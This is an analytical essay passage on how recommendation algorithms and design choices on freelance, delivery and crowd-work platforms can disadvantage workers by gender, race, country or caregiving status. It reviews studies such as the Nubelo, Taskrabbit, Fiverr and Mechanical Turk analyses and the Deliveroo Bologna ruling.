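| Completion speed | Disabled or older workers, people who work with interruptions | Possible; Fiverr scores on-time delivery, which is not the same |
| Career gaps | Mothers, people who have been ill | Possible; Taskrabbit's 30-day window may have a similar effect after a short break |
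| Device | Poorer workers | Possible |
| Name | People of a particular gender, ethnicity or religion | Possible, especially if a language model reads the whole profile |
| Photograph | People of a particular gender, race or age | Bark recommends a good picture; use of what it shows is possible |
| Past task types | Men or women, where they do different work | Documented: Airtasker uses experience in the category |

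A worker can find out that a client has set a filter, but may never discover that a model has learned to score early log-ins or a particular phone model slightly higher. A platform could also guess gender from photographs, as Zheng did, without asking anyone for it.

### How a model would learn to use country

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) identifies geographic location as a feature that can still encode protected attributes after a platform has deleted them. On freelance marketplaces, location also affects who gets hired.

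In *Geographical Discrimination in Digital Labor Platforms*, Galperin and Greppi (2017) obtained internal records from March 2012 to December 2015 for Nubelo, a Spanish-language freelance marketplace. (Williams and colleagues cite the study but name the platform as Freelancer.) About two thirds of the employers were in Spain, while most of the workers were in Latin America. Spain had 37% of the workers, but they won 65% of the contracts from Spanish employers.

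Those workers might have been more experienced, or have bid on different jobs. Galperin and Greppi therefore selected 2,500 jobs for which a Spanish employer had received bids from both Spain and abroad and hired someone. They compared the 46,799 bids within each job, adjusting for price, how quickly the worker bid, experience, feedback, profile completeness and whether the worker and employer had worked together before. The average bid had a 5.3% chance of winning. Being outside Spain reduced the chance by 2.2 percentage points.

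The study's 42% penalty is the 2.2-point gap divided by 5.3%, which is the average for all bidders, not for Spaniards. If half of the bids came from Spain, the chances would be 6.4% for a Spanish bidder and 4.2% for a foreign one, which is 34% lower. An earlier analysis of Nubelo, *Discrimination in online contracting* (2015), gave 15% as its most conservative estimate of the penalty and found no evidence of discrimination against women. Both studies found that employers favoured domestic workers, but the size of the effect depends a lot on the method.

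Employers also paid more to hire Spaniards, turning down foreign bids that were 14% lower on average. Galperin and Greppi attribute this to stereotypes that employers fall back on when they know little about a worker. Their explanation fits the finding that the price gap was about three times as large among bidders with poor feedback as among those with good feedback. Language can't explain much of the gap, because nearly everyone spoke Spanish. However, the researchers measured how complete each profile was but not how good its portfolio was, so some of the penalty for foreign workers could reflect differences in quality.

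Now suppose a platform trains a model on hires like these, with a 6.4% chance for Spaniards and 4.2% for equally good Latin Americans. If the model sees country, it will score Spaniards higher because this helps it to predict who gets hired. Suppose the platform deletes country but still records who usually logs in before noon Madrid time, when it is early morning in most of Latin America. Of 100 workers in each group, 90 Spaniards and 30 Latin Americans do so. Clients don't care about log-in times at all, but the hiring rates still differ:

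Early log-in: (90 × 6.4% + 30 × 4.2%) ÷ 120 = 5.9%  
Late log-in: (10 × 6.4% + 70 × 4.2%) ÷ 80 = 4.5%

The model learns to give higher scores to workers who log in early. Deleting country narrows the gap in average score between Spaniards and Latin Americans from 2.2 percentage points to 0.8. But if the platform recommends only the workers with the higher score, it recommends 90% of the Spaniards and 30% of the Latin Americans, a selection-rate ratio of 0.33.

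Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, make a similar case for deleting the protected attribute as a partial remedy. Across several datasets, models that didn't use it treated groups more equally and were almost as accurate. Höltgen and Oliver also show that logistic regression, a common type of model, can exaggerate inequality when it uses the attribute, by selecting two groups at rates further apart than their outcomes in the training data.

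A preference for domestic workers would affect far more people on a global marketplace. According to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), clients in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada posted about half of the English-language jobs priced in dollars on Freelancer.com in 2019, while 28% of the freelancers were in India. Some clients state such preferences themselves. Williams and colleagues cite a job post in which the client told people from Bangladesh and Pakistan to expect automatic rejection.

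### When is a proxy a fair predictor?

A feature can correlate with gender or nationality and still matter for the job. A client whose online shop breaks down on a Friday evening needs a developer who can work that night. Ignoring availability would also hurt developers, who would receive invitations they have to refuse, and refusing could lower their ranking on a platform like Taskrabbit.

Deleting every proxy would also make predictions worse. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) points out that deleting a variable also removes useful information. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) took 709,000 résumés from IT firms and removed words that predicted gender. This eliminated much of the gendered information, but removing more words past a certain point made their screening algorithm perform worse.

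The Nubelo study may provide the best argument for keeping such features. Employers penalised foreigners most when they had little reliable information about them. If a platform hid workers' on-time delivery rates because they correlate with gender, clients might rely more on names and countries.

But many jobs don't need what the feature measures. A translator with a week to finish a document doesn't have to answer messages within ten minutes or be awake at 3 a.m. Tan and colleagues discuss the same problem with hobbies. Membership of a robotics club might reasonably suggest technical interest, so not every effect of a hobby is bias. Relevance to the job can't explain all of their results, though. When résumés differed only in the listed language, all four models in that test chose the Chinese-associated version most often, even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

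A platform can partly settle such disputes by checking whether the feature predicts performance equally well within each group. Suppose 80 of 100 workers in Group A reply quickly, compared with 30 of 100 in Group B, and the platform looks at how many of them get good ratings:

| | Quick repliers with good ratings | Slow repliers with good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 90% |
| Group B | 80% | 80% |
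| Everyone | 87% | 82% |

Quick replies seem to predict good work in the combined data, but they don't predict it within either group. A model trained on this data would reward quick replies only because Group A replies faster and has better ratings. Clients may be rating Group A more generously. The platform could stop using reply speed and still tell good workers from bad ones just as well within each group.

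A feature may also predict performance in one group but not in another. For example, slow replies might predict performance for workers in the client's time zone but not for those outside it. Ceccon and colleagues propose a related check for whole models, which includes comparing how well the model separates good outcomes from bad ones in each group. They treat a large difference as a warning that the labels may be biased.

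The test needs a measure of performance that clients' prejudice can't easily distort. If clients forgive slow men but mark down slow women, ratings will make speed look important for women's work. Missed deadlines would be a better measure, although the platform has this data only for people who were hired. The test also requires data on who belongs to which group, so a company that has deleted gender from all its records can't run the test for gender.

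Even if a feature passes the test, the platform still has to decide how much weight to give it. Night availability could predict on-time delivery equally well in Groups A and B, and the selection-rate ratio would still be 0.5. That ratio may be acceptable when the client is a shop that has to reopen by morning. But if the client would be happy to have the work on Thursday, night availability is useful only because of the platform's deadline.

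## Which design choices disadvantage workers?

A platform with complete and accurate records could still give some groups less work. Its designers decide what the software maximises, which workers qualify for a task and what clients see on a profile. Any of these decisions can favour people whose circumstances suit the design.

### What the software maximises

Suppose a parent takes 5 jobs a week and satisfies 98% of clients, while a full-time freelancer takes 20 and satisfies 94%. The parent averages 4.9 satisfied clients a week and the freelancer averages 18.8. Given these same records, the software puts the parent first if it ranks workers by the chance that a client will be satisfied, but the freelancer first if it ranks them by the number of satisfied clients.

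Upwork's Job Success Score is a percentage, so it is closer to the first approach, ranking by the chance of satisfaction. Taskrabbit promotes Taskers who accept and complete more tasks, which is closer to the second, ranking by the amount of work done. A platform that takes a commission on every job has a reason to prefer the second, since the full-timer brings in about four times as much as the parent. But a client with one job to fill gains nothing from the full-timer's other 19 jobs. The first approach would serve that client better, as long as the parent has time for the job.

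*Impact of Task Recommendation Systems in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Borchert, Hirth and colleagues, 2017) simulates a microtask platform with and without a simple recommender to test how recommending tasks affects workers' earnings. Nobody in the simulation is prejudiced, and success at a task depends only on skill and luck.

Specialised workers are very good at one category of task. Average workers favour at least two categories and are moderately good at each. Both types have a low chance of success at anything else, and they earn money only when they succeed. All workers first complete training tasks in every category. The recommender then picks a category in which the worker has succeeded more than 50% of the time, a level that someone without the right skills is unlikely to reach. If several categories qualify, it picks one at random, and if none does, it picks the worker's best. It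 then offers the task in that category that pays most per minute.

The baseline is a version that offers any open task at random. In both versions, workers turn down half of the unsuitable offers and look for a suitable task themselves. Borchert and colleagues ran both versions with the same workers and tasks, once for a small, busy platform and once for a large, quiet one:

| | Small, busy platform | Large, quiet platform |
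|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 100 |
| Average time between new batches of tasks | 4.3 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| Task categories | 4 | 20 |
| Share of specialised workers | 10% | 90% |
| Specialised workers' chance of success in their category | 90% | 75% |
| Average workers' chance of success in favoured categories | 70% | 55% |
| **Effect of the recommender** | | |
| Earned more and succeeded more often | 74.5% | 54.4% |
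| Earned more but succeeded less often | 23.5% | 19.2% |
| Earned less but succeeded more often | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| Earned less and succeeded less often | 0.7% | 17.8% |

Most workers earned more with the recommender. Borchert and colleagues report that 17.8% of workers on the large platform lost out, but this figure excludes those who succeeded more often and still earned less. Including them, 26.4% of workers on the large platform earned less, compared with 2.0% on the small one. Most of the losses were small.

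The two platforms differ in every setting, so the simulation can't show which setting caused the extra losses. Scarce work is a likely reason, since the large platform had about 29 times as many workers for each new batch of tasks, and a well-paid task taken by one worker is unavailable to the others. Some of the losses may be due to chance, because each run covered only six simulated hours. The simulation also measures gains against random offers. On a real platform without a recommender, workers would search for tasks they are good at, so the gains would probably be smaller.

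The 50% threshold could easily affect the two types of worker differently, although Borchert and colleagues don't report separate results for them. Suppose the training consists of ten tasks per category. An average worker on the large platform, who succeeds 55% of the time in a favoured category, has a 50% chance of getting five or fewer right. The recommender would then overlook that category unless the worker had no better one. For a specialised worker, who succeeds 75% of the time, the chance is only 8%.

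### Approval rates and badges

Clients on Mechanical Turk can require a minimum approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. This quickly screens out bots and careless workers, but it is much harder on newcomers than on veterans. *Unveiling the Inter-Related Preferences of Crowdworkers* (Dutta, Linder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 148 Mechanical Turk workers, who had done a median of 24,170 tasks and had a median approval rate of 100%. If a client requires 95%, someone with that many tasks could have 1,208 rejections and still qualify. A newcomer with one rejection in their first ten tasks would need ten more approvals in a row to qualify.

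The rule also excludes good newcomers by chance. Suppose clients accept 97% of a worker's tasks in the long run. After 20 tasks, the worker has a 12% chance of having an acceptance rate below 95%. The chance is still 8% after 100 tasks and falls below 1% only after several hundred. A group that joined the platform recently, or whose members can work only a few hours a week, will be excluded from more tasks even if its members are just as good as others.

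A client could get the same protection by giving newcomers a few paid tasks with known answers. The platform could also exclude workers only when their record is long enough to show that they are below the threshold. Badges need similar care, because requiring an unbroken run of perfect ratings can turn a small gap in ratings into a large gap in who earns the badge.

Giving newcomers another way to prove themselves can backfire. In *Q&A*, Livingston (2026) interviewed Chenhui Guo, who studied a large platform that let freelancers attach a deposit to their bids, with a suggested amount of 10% of the bid. Freelancers got the deposit back if they weren't hired or if they finished the job successfully. Otherwise, it went to charity. Employers were less likely to hire freelancers who offered a deposit, perhaps because they wondered why a good freelancer would need to.

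Employers had reason to see the deposit as a sign of a weak candidate, since freelancers who used it later received lower ratings, took longer and got fewer repeat jobs. But a capable newcomer who offered one may have looked weak too. The deposit also requires spare cash, which people looking for work may not have. Guo recommends that platforms test such features on a small scale first.

### Rewards for constant availability

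The best-documented case of an availability rule comes from food delivery, which is done in person. Every Monday, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book shifts for the following week. The 15% of riders with the best scores could start booking at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00 and everyone else at 17:00, when many of the shifts had already been taken.

Deliveroo calculated the score from two measures, *reliability* and *participation*, each based on 14 days of work. Reliability fell when riders booked a shift and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. They had to be inside the delivery zone to log in, so sick riders couldn't do it from home. Participation depended on how often riders made themselves available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday.

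A rider who testified for the unions said that someone in the first group could book as many as 40 hours a week, compared with 13 to 17 in the second group and one or two in the third. The rider once cancelled some weekend shifts late, and their reliability fell from 86% to 81%, which moved them from the second group to the third. By the rider's figures, they could then book at least 11 fewer hours a week. This is one person's experience, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice.

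Three local unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna held that the booking system was discriminatory. Deliveroo had argued that it neither knew nor wanted to know why a rider missed a shift. The court found that this was the problem, because the score treated a rider who skipped work for a trivial reason the same as one who was on strike. It called this indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that looks neutral but puts a particular group at a disadvantage.

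The ruling was mainly about strikers, whom Italian law protects from discrimination as people with trade union beliefs. The court applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill, disabled or looking after a sick child. A potential disadvantage was enough, so the court did not have to establish how many riders had lost work for each reason.

Deliveroo replied that riders could also log in without booking, but the court found that booked shifts could take up most or all of the available work. It also noted that staff could preserve a rider's score by using a program to simulate attendance in two cases, when an accident affected consecutive shifts or when the site crashed. Deliveroo could therefore have allowed for illness or strikes too, but chose not to.

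Deliveroo had dropped the system in November 2020, so the court could only order the company to deal with the consequences. It had to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the order on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*.

*Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes the ruling as unprecedented in Europe and, in its subtitle, attributes the discrimination to the "blindness" of Frank, Deliveroo's algorithm. Deliveroo, however, said that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking scores. A fairly simple scoring rule was enough to put riders at a disadvantage.

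Deliveroo had good reason to reward early cancellation, since it lets other riders take the shifts and customers get their food. The court objected only to the lack of any way to excuse a missed shift for a proven and legally protected reason. Deliveroo could have left such shifts out of the 14-day calculation and kept the incentive for everyone else.

Many online freelancers feel they must always be reachable. *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (Kim, Sawyer and Dunn, 2025) followed 105 Upwork freelancers over five years. A third of the women had started on the platform because of family responsibilities, compared with 5% of the men. One woman described answering clients from the hospital just after giving birth. Men also felt pressure to be available, but women more often had to be available while caring for someone.

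Women's median working time on Upwork fell from nine hours a week to one over the study, while men's stayed at about five. This fits the idea that having to be constantly available pushes carers out, but some of these women may have found better work elsewhere. Only about 25 women and 23 men answered the question about working time in the last round. The effect of Upwork's software is also hard to separate from that of demanding clients, who would expect quick replies on any platform.

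The way a platform measures response time can further disadvantage freelancers who work limited hours. Suppose a freelancer answers every message within an hour while working, but works only from 9:00 to 15:00 on weekdays. If messages arrive evenly through the week, 82% of them arrive outside those hours, and the freelancer looks slow. A platform could let freelancers state their hours and count response time only during them. Clients would then know when to expect a reply, which is more useful to most of them than an average response time. Clients with urgent work could search for someone who is working now.

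### Country limits, names and photographs

A country filter excludes workers entirely, whereas a low ranking only makes them less likely to be hired. On Nubelo, being outside Spain lowered a bidder's chance of winning, but a Spain-only filter would have reduced it to zero, however good the bidder was.

Some clients need to filter workers by country, for example because they are surveying voters in one country or because the law restricts where they can send their data. Others use country as a substitute for something else. A firm that wants a developer who works during New York office hours might choose "U.S. only". This excludes a developer in Bogotá, which is never more than an hour from New York time, but includes one in Honolulu, which is five or six hours behind. A filter for working hours would suit the firm better and let the developer in Bogotá apply. If the client is worried about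 language, a short language test would be more informative than the worker's country.

Names and photographs help clients trust someone they have never met, and may discourage fraud. But a platform can check a freelancer's identity without showing clients a face. It could mark the profile as verified and reveal the photograph only after the client has hired the freelancer. Clients hiring for in-person work, such as Taskrabbit's, would still be able to recognise the worker at the door.

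Hiding names would probably help less if the profile still showed the worker's country, which mattered more than gender in Zheng's experiment. Hiding too much could also hurt foreign workers, since employers on Nubelo penalised them most when they knew little else about them. A platform that removes photographs should therefore make work samples and past results easier to find.

### Stars or thumbs

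The home-services platform with the 9% pay gap between white and non-white workers used customers' ratings to calculate pay. It then replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without advance notice. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues compared ratings and incomes before and after the change for a 2025 study in *Nature*, using nearly 70,000 observations.

Before the change, White workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to get a perfect rating, according to Rice Business, the business school where Jun works. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that racial gaps in ratings and income were no longer observed after the change. Rice Business says the disparity disappeared entirely for new workers, but it may have taken longer to close for workers with old star ratings.

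The researchers suggest that a choice between good and bad leaves less room for subtle bias. A customer who would give a white worker five stars and an equally good non-white worker four would probably give both a thumbs up. But this can't explain the whole effect. If the gap of 3.5 percentage points came only from customers giving four stars instead of five, it would have lowered non-white workers' average rating by 0.035 stars. Their average was actually 0.07 stars lower. Assuming both figures cover the same ratings, non-white workers must also have received more ratings of three stars or fewer. Some customers may therefore have judged the work differently when they had only two options.

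The team's online experiments support this. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale, but their beliefs affected their ratings less when they rated with a thumbs up or down. Telling participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad also helped, even when they used five stars, so a platform that wants to keep its stars could start by giving raters that instruction.

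The study of the platform covered only male workers and one company, and its comparison of two periods can't completely rule out other changes at the same time. The customers had also met the workers, which clients on an online marketplace often haven't. Still, I find this stronger evidence about real ratings than the experiments on Mechanical Turk, because the customers were paying and their ratings affected workers' income. The researchers add that people in online panels may guess what a study is about and hide their prejudice, and that detecting small effects requires large samples. This could be why Thebault-Spieker and colleagues found no significant bias among 818 people.

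Platforms use five stars so that clients can distinguish excellent workers from good ones, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating loses some of this information. The researchers doubt that most star ratings measure such fine differences. If a client needs more detail, the researchers suggest asking several specific questions, each with two possible answers. Katherine DeCelles, another member of the team, told the Rotman School that platforms could also collect detailed feedback that doesn't affect pay, and check regularly for patterns that suggest bias.

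If a platform switches to a thumbs-up rating scale and nearly everyone gets a thumbs up, its designers have to rank workers by something else. If they choose the number of completed jobs or the speed of replies, they may replace a racial disadvantage with one for newcomers or carers.

### Assumptions about workers' lives

Some design standards are so ordinary that designers may not notice them, such as the assumption that a user has a private phone, can work openly at home and controls the money they earn. *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022) studied low-income women in India who used a crowd work platform. It found that many had to ask relatives for permission to work, received little encouragement and often worked where they had to hide what they were doing. The work was hard on their physical and emotional wellbeing, but it also gave them more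 confidence and autonomy.

Suppose one of these women shares a phone with her husband. An evening notification could reveal work she has kept secret, and if he has the phone when an offer arrives, the platform may record that she ignored it. If the platform pays only into a bank account he controls, she may have little reason to continue. A recommender that learns from her behaviour would wrongly classify her as uninterested in the work, even though its records of what she did were accurate.

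Microsoft Research's *Project Karya*, which describes a smartphone platform for language tasks in India, observes that most low-income households there have access to a smartphone. However, women in these households may not always be able to use the phone when they like. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, describes a trial in and around Kolkata in which researchers worked with Karya to offer flexible tasks on a phone. Only 36% of the women in the trial had the final say over whether they took a paid job.

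Flexibility can make a large difference to who works. In another Indian trial, described on a World Bank blog, 56% of housewives took a job when they could do it at home, compared with 27% when the same job was in an office. Higher pay did not increase the share who accepted, even when it exceeded what their husbands earned. Raising rates may therefore not help a platform attract such workers.

Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025) found that remote work reduced accuracy by 4% and speed by 20%. If a platform ranks workers by speed, someone who works at home with interruptions will fall behind even though their work is nearly as accurate. Ranking by speed may also hurt the platform. If allowing people to work at home doubled the number of workers, as in the housewives trial, and each was 20% slower, total output per hour would still be 60% higher. These figures come from different studies, so this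 is only a rough illustration. Most labelling tasks don't have to be finished within a minute, so a platform could set a deadline and rank people by accuracy.

Designing for desktop computers can also disadvantage workers. Dutta and colleagues point out that microtask platforms and the tools that help workers find tasks are mostly designed for desktop computers. Of the 148 workers in their survey, 35 preferred phones or tablets both for finding tasks and for doing them, while the largest group, of 66, had little wish for better support on such devices. The survey may understate demand for a mobile version, because 79% of the respondents had worked on Mechanical Turk for at least two years and had already found a way to live with its design, while people who own only a phone may never have joined.

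Language can exclude people in the same way. Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*, note that most research on crowd work has involved people who know computers and English well. They built an Android app that let people in rural India type out handwritten words in Hindi or Marathi. On a platform with an English interface, many of them might never complete a first task. The recommender would then have no record showing that they could read a handwritten page better than most of its users.

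## What have studies of crowd work platforms found?

Williams and colleagues surveyed 100 Toloka workers about their experiences but did not examine any recommendations, so the survey cannot show whether biased datasets and design standards lead to biased recommendations. The workers lived in 16 Latin American and Caribbean countries, and half were women. When the researchers asked whether gender plays a role in the outcomes of crowd work, most disagreed, with an average answer of 2.10 out of 5. (The paper describes its answer scale in two incompatible ways, but the workers' comments fit disagreement.) One wrote that a man or a woman could do the same job, and another called the role of gender "an ideological creation".

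Williams and colleagues had expected women to report more difficulties. They suggest that workers may consider Toloka fair because they can't see how its algorithm treats them. If so, the workers' answers are weak evidence of whether the algorithm treats them fairly.

Williams and colleagues cite only one study of platforms for the claim itself, *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* by Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017). They also cite it for the statements that algorithms assign women fewer tasks and that women sometimes receive lower payments, but Hannák and colleagues measured neither. They studied how workers appear to clients on two freelance marketplaces, and deliberately left out microtask platforms like Toloka, where clients take little notice of who does a task.

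### Reviews and ratings on Taskrabbit and Fiverr

In late 2015, Hannák and colleagues collected about 13,500 worker profiles. The 3,707 Taskrabbit profiles covered every worker in the 30 US cities where the platform then operated. The 9,788 Fiverr profiles came from nine randomly chosen subcategories, such as databases, translation and T-shirts.

Neither Taskrabbit nor Fiverr listed workers' gender or race, so two people on Mechanical Turk looked at each profile picture and chose a gender and one of three races (White, Black or Asian). The study therefore measures how others perceive workers' gender and race, which is also what clients react to. The labels were missing for 12% of workers on Taskrabbit and 56% on Fiverr, where many people had no picture or used one that didn't show a person.

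The researchers then used regressions to compare workers with similar records. Their model for the number of reviews predicts its logarithm, so a coefficient of b multiplies the expected number by e^b. On Taskrabbit, the coefficient for White women compared with White men was −0.105:

e^(−0.105) = 0.90

White women had 10% fewer reviews than White men with the same number of completed tasks, similar ratings and similar activity on the site. Without these adjustments, White women had 39% fewer reviews, with an average of 35 compared with 57 for White men.

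The adjusted figure could hide a disadvantage for women. If Taskrabbit showed women to fewer clients, they would complete fewer tasks, but the adjustment would compare them only with men who had completed equally few. The 10% gap mostly reflects how often clients leave a review after a job, not how often they hire women.

On Fiverr, Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than White workers. Among men, the gap was 32%. The Fiverr regression doesn't include the number of completed tasks, so these gaps could reflect fewer tasks, fewer reviews per task, or both.

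Black workers also had lower ratings on both sites. On Taskrabbit, their odds of a higher rating were 26% lower than those of similar White workers, but the difference in ratings was small. White workers averaged 0.98 out of 1 and Black workers 0.97, and the median was 1 for both groups. A small gap can still matter near a threshold, such as the 98% positive reviews that very active workers needed for "Elite" status on Taskrabbit.

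Racial gaps in ratings disappeared after one home-services platform adopted a thumbs up or thumbs down scale, but this kind of scale doesn't guarantee equal ratings. Taskrabbit's clients were already using one in 2015, and ratings there were still unequal.

On Fiverr, Black workers' odds of a higher rating were 36% lower than White workers', and women's were 19% higher than men's. Asian workers' odds were 20% lower than White workers', although they had higher ratings according to the paper's summary. The average ratings, 3.3 stars for White workers and 3.0 for Black workers, seem to count people without ratings as zero, since the median for workers with no picture is 0 on a scale that starts at 1. Some of the racial gap may therefore come from Black workers who had no ratings yet, not from clients who rated them badly.

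Reviewers on Fiverr also used adjectives more often in negative comments about Black workers than in those about other workers. An adjective such as "careless" describes the person rather than one job, so a client who reads it may expect the next job to go badly too. A language model that uses client feedback to recommend freelancers may predict the same. Hannák and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind on Taskrabbit, perhaps because people write less harshly about someone they have met.

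### Who ranked lower on Taskrabbit?

To study rankings, the researchers searched every task category in Taskrabbit's ten largest cities and recorded each worker's position. They compared workers with the same average rating, number of reviews, number of completed tasks, length of membership and recent activity. Compared with White workers, Black workers ranked slightly lower and Asian workers ranked higher. Gender made no significant difference.

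The picture changed when the model allowed the effect of gender to differ by race. The effect for Black women is the sum of three coefficients, one for women, one for Black workers and one for the combination:

−0.468 − 0.428 + 1.300 = +0.404

The same calculation for each group gives these results:

| Group | Sum of coefficients | Odds of a higher position, compared with similar White men |
|---|---|---|
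| White women | −0.468 | 37% lower |
| Black men | −0.428 | 35% lower |
| Black women | +0.404 | 50% higher |
| Asian men | +0.194 | 21% higher |
| Asian women | +0.090 | 9% higher |

Black women thus ranked higher than similar White men. Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces*, a news report about the study, says instead that the algorithm consistently placed both White and Black women lower than others. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, quotes only the simpler result that Black workers ranked lower, which would also mislead readers about Black women.

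The coefficients imply that if a White man has a 50% chance of appearing in the top half of a list, a similar White woman has a 39% chance and a similar Black woman 60%. These differences seem too large to call subtle, as Christo Wilson, who led the research, does in the news report. However, the same worker often appeared in several lists, and the paper describes no adjustment for this, so the results may be less certain than they look.

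When Hannák and colleagues analysed New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Chicago separately, the results for women also had opposite signs in New York and San Francisco. It is unclear in which of the two women ranked lower, because the signs in the city results seem to be reversed relative to the combined results. For example, newer members appear to rank higher in the combined data but lower in all four cities.

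Men had better median positions than women in all four task categories the paper plots (handyman work, moving, party planning and shopping). The gap was largest for party planning and smallest for moving. These figures compare all the men with all the women in a category, regardless of experience, which may be why they show a gap while the combined regression doesn't.

Hannák and colleagues don't believe Taskrabbit intended this. They think its algorithm probably learned from clients' behaviour, including biased ratings and reviews. But biased ratings and reviews can't fully explain the differences in the table. The regression compares workers with the same average rating and number of reviews, which would remove most of the effect of biased ratings on Black workers' ranking. The remaining differences probably come from something the researchers didn't measure, such as clicks on profiles,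 or from a way of using ratings that their model doesn't capture. For example, they mention that the algorithm may give extra weight to negative feedback.

On Fiverr, they found no correlation between ranking and gender or race, either in workers' average positions or in whether workers appeared in the top 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of results. But nothing else they measured correlated with position either, not even ratings, which Fiverr said it used. The result would be stronger evidence of fairness if their model had explained the ranking and race and gender had still played no role. Fiverr also ranks services rather than people, so the researchers had to average the positions of each worker's services, which could hide a real difference.

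### The limits of the 2015 data, and later audits

Hannák and colleagues found correlations but say they can't identify the causes. They had no data on who got hired. They also didn't know where clients lived, so a preference for workers from the same town could look like a racial preference. Wilson adds that the men offering personal shopping might have done better work, which he doesn't believe but couldn't rule out.

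Workers who had closed their accounts before the researchers collected the data are also missing, which could hide part of any disadvantage.

The study describes two websites as they were more than a decade ago. Taskrabbit now tells workers that accepting and completing more tasks raises their position, and Fiverr has added success scores and AI search. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the study's data as unavailable, so other researchers can't easily check the original analysis. Hannák and colleagues chose not to release the data because workers might not expect anyone to use their profiles this way.

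In *Fairness in Online Jobs* (2020), Amer-Yahia, Elbassuoni and colleagues later studied how Taskrabbit ranks workers and how Google's job search ranks jobs. They propose an unfairness score for each combination of group, search and location. The score for Black women, for example, is the average distance between their rankings and those of Black men, White women and Asian women, the groups that differ from them in only one respect. If those distances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is 0.4.

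This suits a site where the pattern changes from city to city and Black women and Black men fare differently. But a distance doesn't show direction, so a group that ranks unusually high can get the same score as one that ranks unusually low. Someone still has to check the lists to see which groups ranked lower.

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) also used Taskrabbit rankings, but from only three searches. Its researchers chose these searches to suit an experiment, not to represent the site.

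Findings from Taskrabbit may not apply to other marketplaces. Zheng describes a field experiment by Chan in which employers in an online labour market preferred to hire women in some contexts. According to *Platformization of Inequality*, Galperin found that clients favoured women for work such as translation but not for work such as software development. An average across all jobs could hide this difference.

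*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) studies how language models judge candidates for projects on a large European freelance marketplace. It does not audit the recommender that clients actually use, which draws on freelancers' profiles and histories, clients' characteristics and project descriptions. In the platform's largest market segment, about 90% of freelancers have male first names, so any model trained on that segment's records will have relatively few examples of women to learn from.

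### Unequal pay where clients cannot see gender

Mechanical Turk is a good place to examine whether unequal pay is evidence that a platform recommends better tasks to men. Clients there see only a worker's ID, a string of letters and numbers, so they normally can't prefer men.

Litman, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *The persistence of pay inequality*, analysed nearly 5 million tasks that 12,312 women and 9,959 men completed between January 2016 and June 2017. The tasks were mostly surveys and other research that clients ran through CloudResearch, a service that held data on workers' gender. The researchers left out tasks open to only one gender and follow-up studies in which a client might have known a worker's gender.

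Women earned 60 cents less per hour than men, a gap of 10.5%. The average for everyone was $5.70. The gap narrowed as the researchers adjusted for more factors:

| Adjustment | Remaining gap per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 60 cents |
| Advertised hourly pay of the tasks | 46 cents |
| Also experience, age, race, family, type of task and how early the worker accepted it | 32 cents |

The first adjustment suggests that 14 of the 60 cents came from women doing tasks that advertised lower pay. If Mechanical Turk had shown women worse tasks, the effect would probably appear mainly in those 14 cents. But women could also have seen the same tasks as men and chosen differently. The study has no record of which tasks workers saw, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

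Advertised pay was 28 cents per hour lower for the tasks women did than for the tasks men did, twice the 14 cents. Both figures can be right if each extra dollar of advertised pay raised workers' actual earnings by only about 50 cents (0.14 ÷ 0.28). This could happen if tasks with higher advertised pay often took longer than clients had estimated.

Litman and colleagues couldn't explain why women did tasks with lower advertised pay, though they had expected to. Men and women did much the same types of task, and the gap in advertised pay existed within each type and at every hour of the day. Family responsibilities don't seem to explain it either. The gap was 30 cents among people who had never married and 16 cents among married people. It was also larger among workers without children than among those with children.

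Experience may explain a little of the gap in advertised pay. Experienced workers tended to find better-paid tasks, and 43% of the men had completed more than 1,000 tasks, compared with 33% of the women. Among these most experienced workers, the gap was only 18 cents. But after all the adjustments, the advertised pay for women's tasks was still 21 cents per hour lower.

The researchers attribute the final 32 cents in the table to men completing tasks faster. They infer this from what the other factors leave unexplained. They couldn't measure speed properly because workers can accept several tasks at once and leave some waiting.

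### What interruptions cost

A second study, *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market* (Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues, 2023), had better data on timing because it used records from a browser plug-in that logged when workers accepted and submitted each task. The researchers were able to infer gender from first names for 1,805 of the 2,683 workers. Those 1,805 workers had completed about 1.6 million of the roughly 2.5 million tasks in the data.

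Women on Mechanical Turk earned about 20% less per hour than men. They completed about as many tasks per month, and the researchers found no significant difference in the tasks men and women chose. But women took an average of 2.25 minutes per task, compared with 1.95 for men. The platform pays by the task, so taking longer on each one lowers hourly pay.

Much of the difference in speed seems to come from interruptions. Clients often post large batches of similar tasks, such as 1,000 images to classify, and workers get faster as they go through a batch. Women took longer breaks between tasks and completed fewer tasks in one sitting. In an earlier version of the study, Adams-Prassl (2021) attributes about half of the pay gap to differences in working patterns. Breaks slowed men and women equally, but women had more of them.

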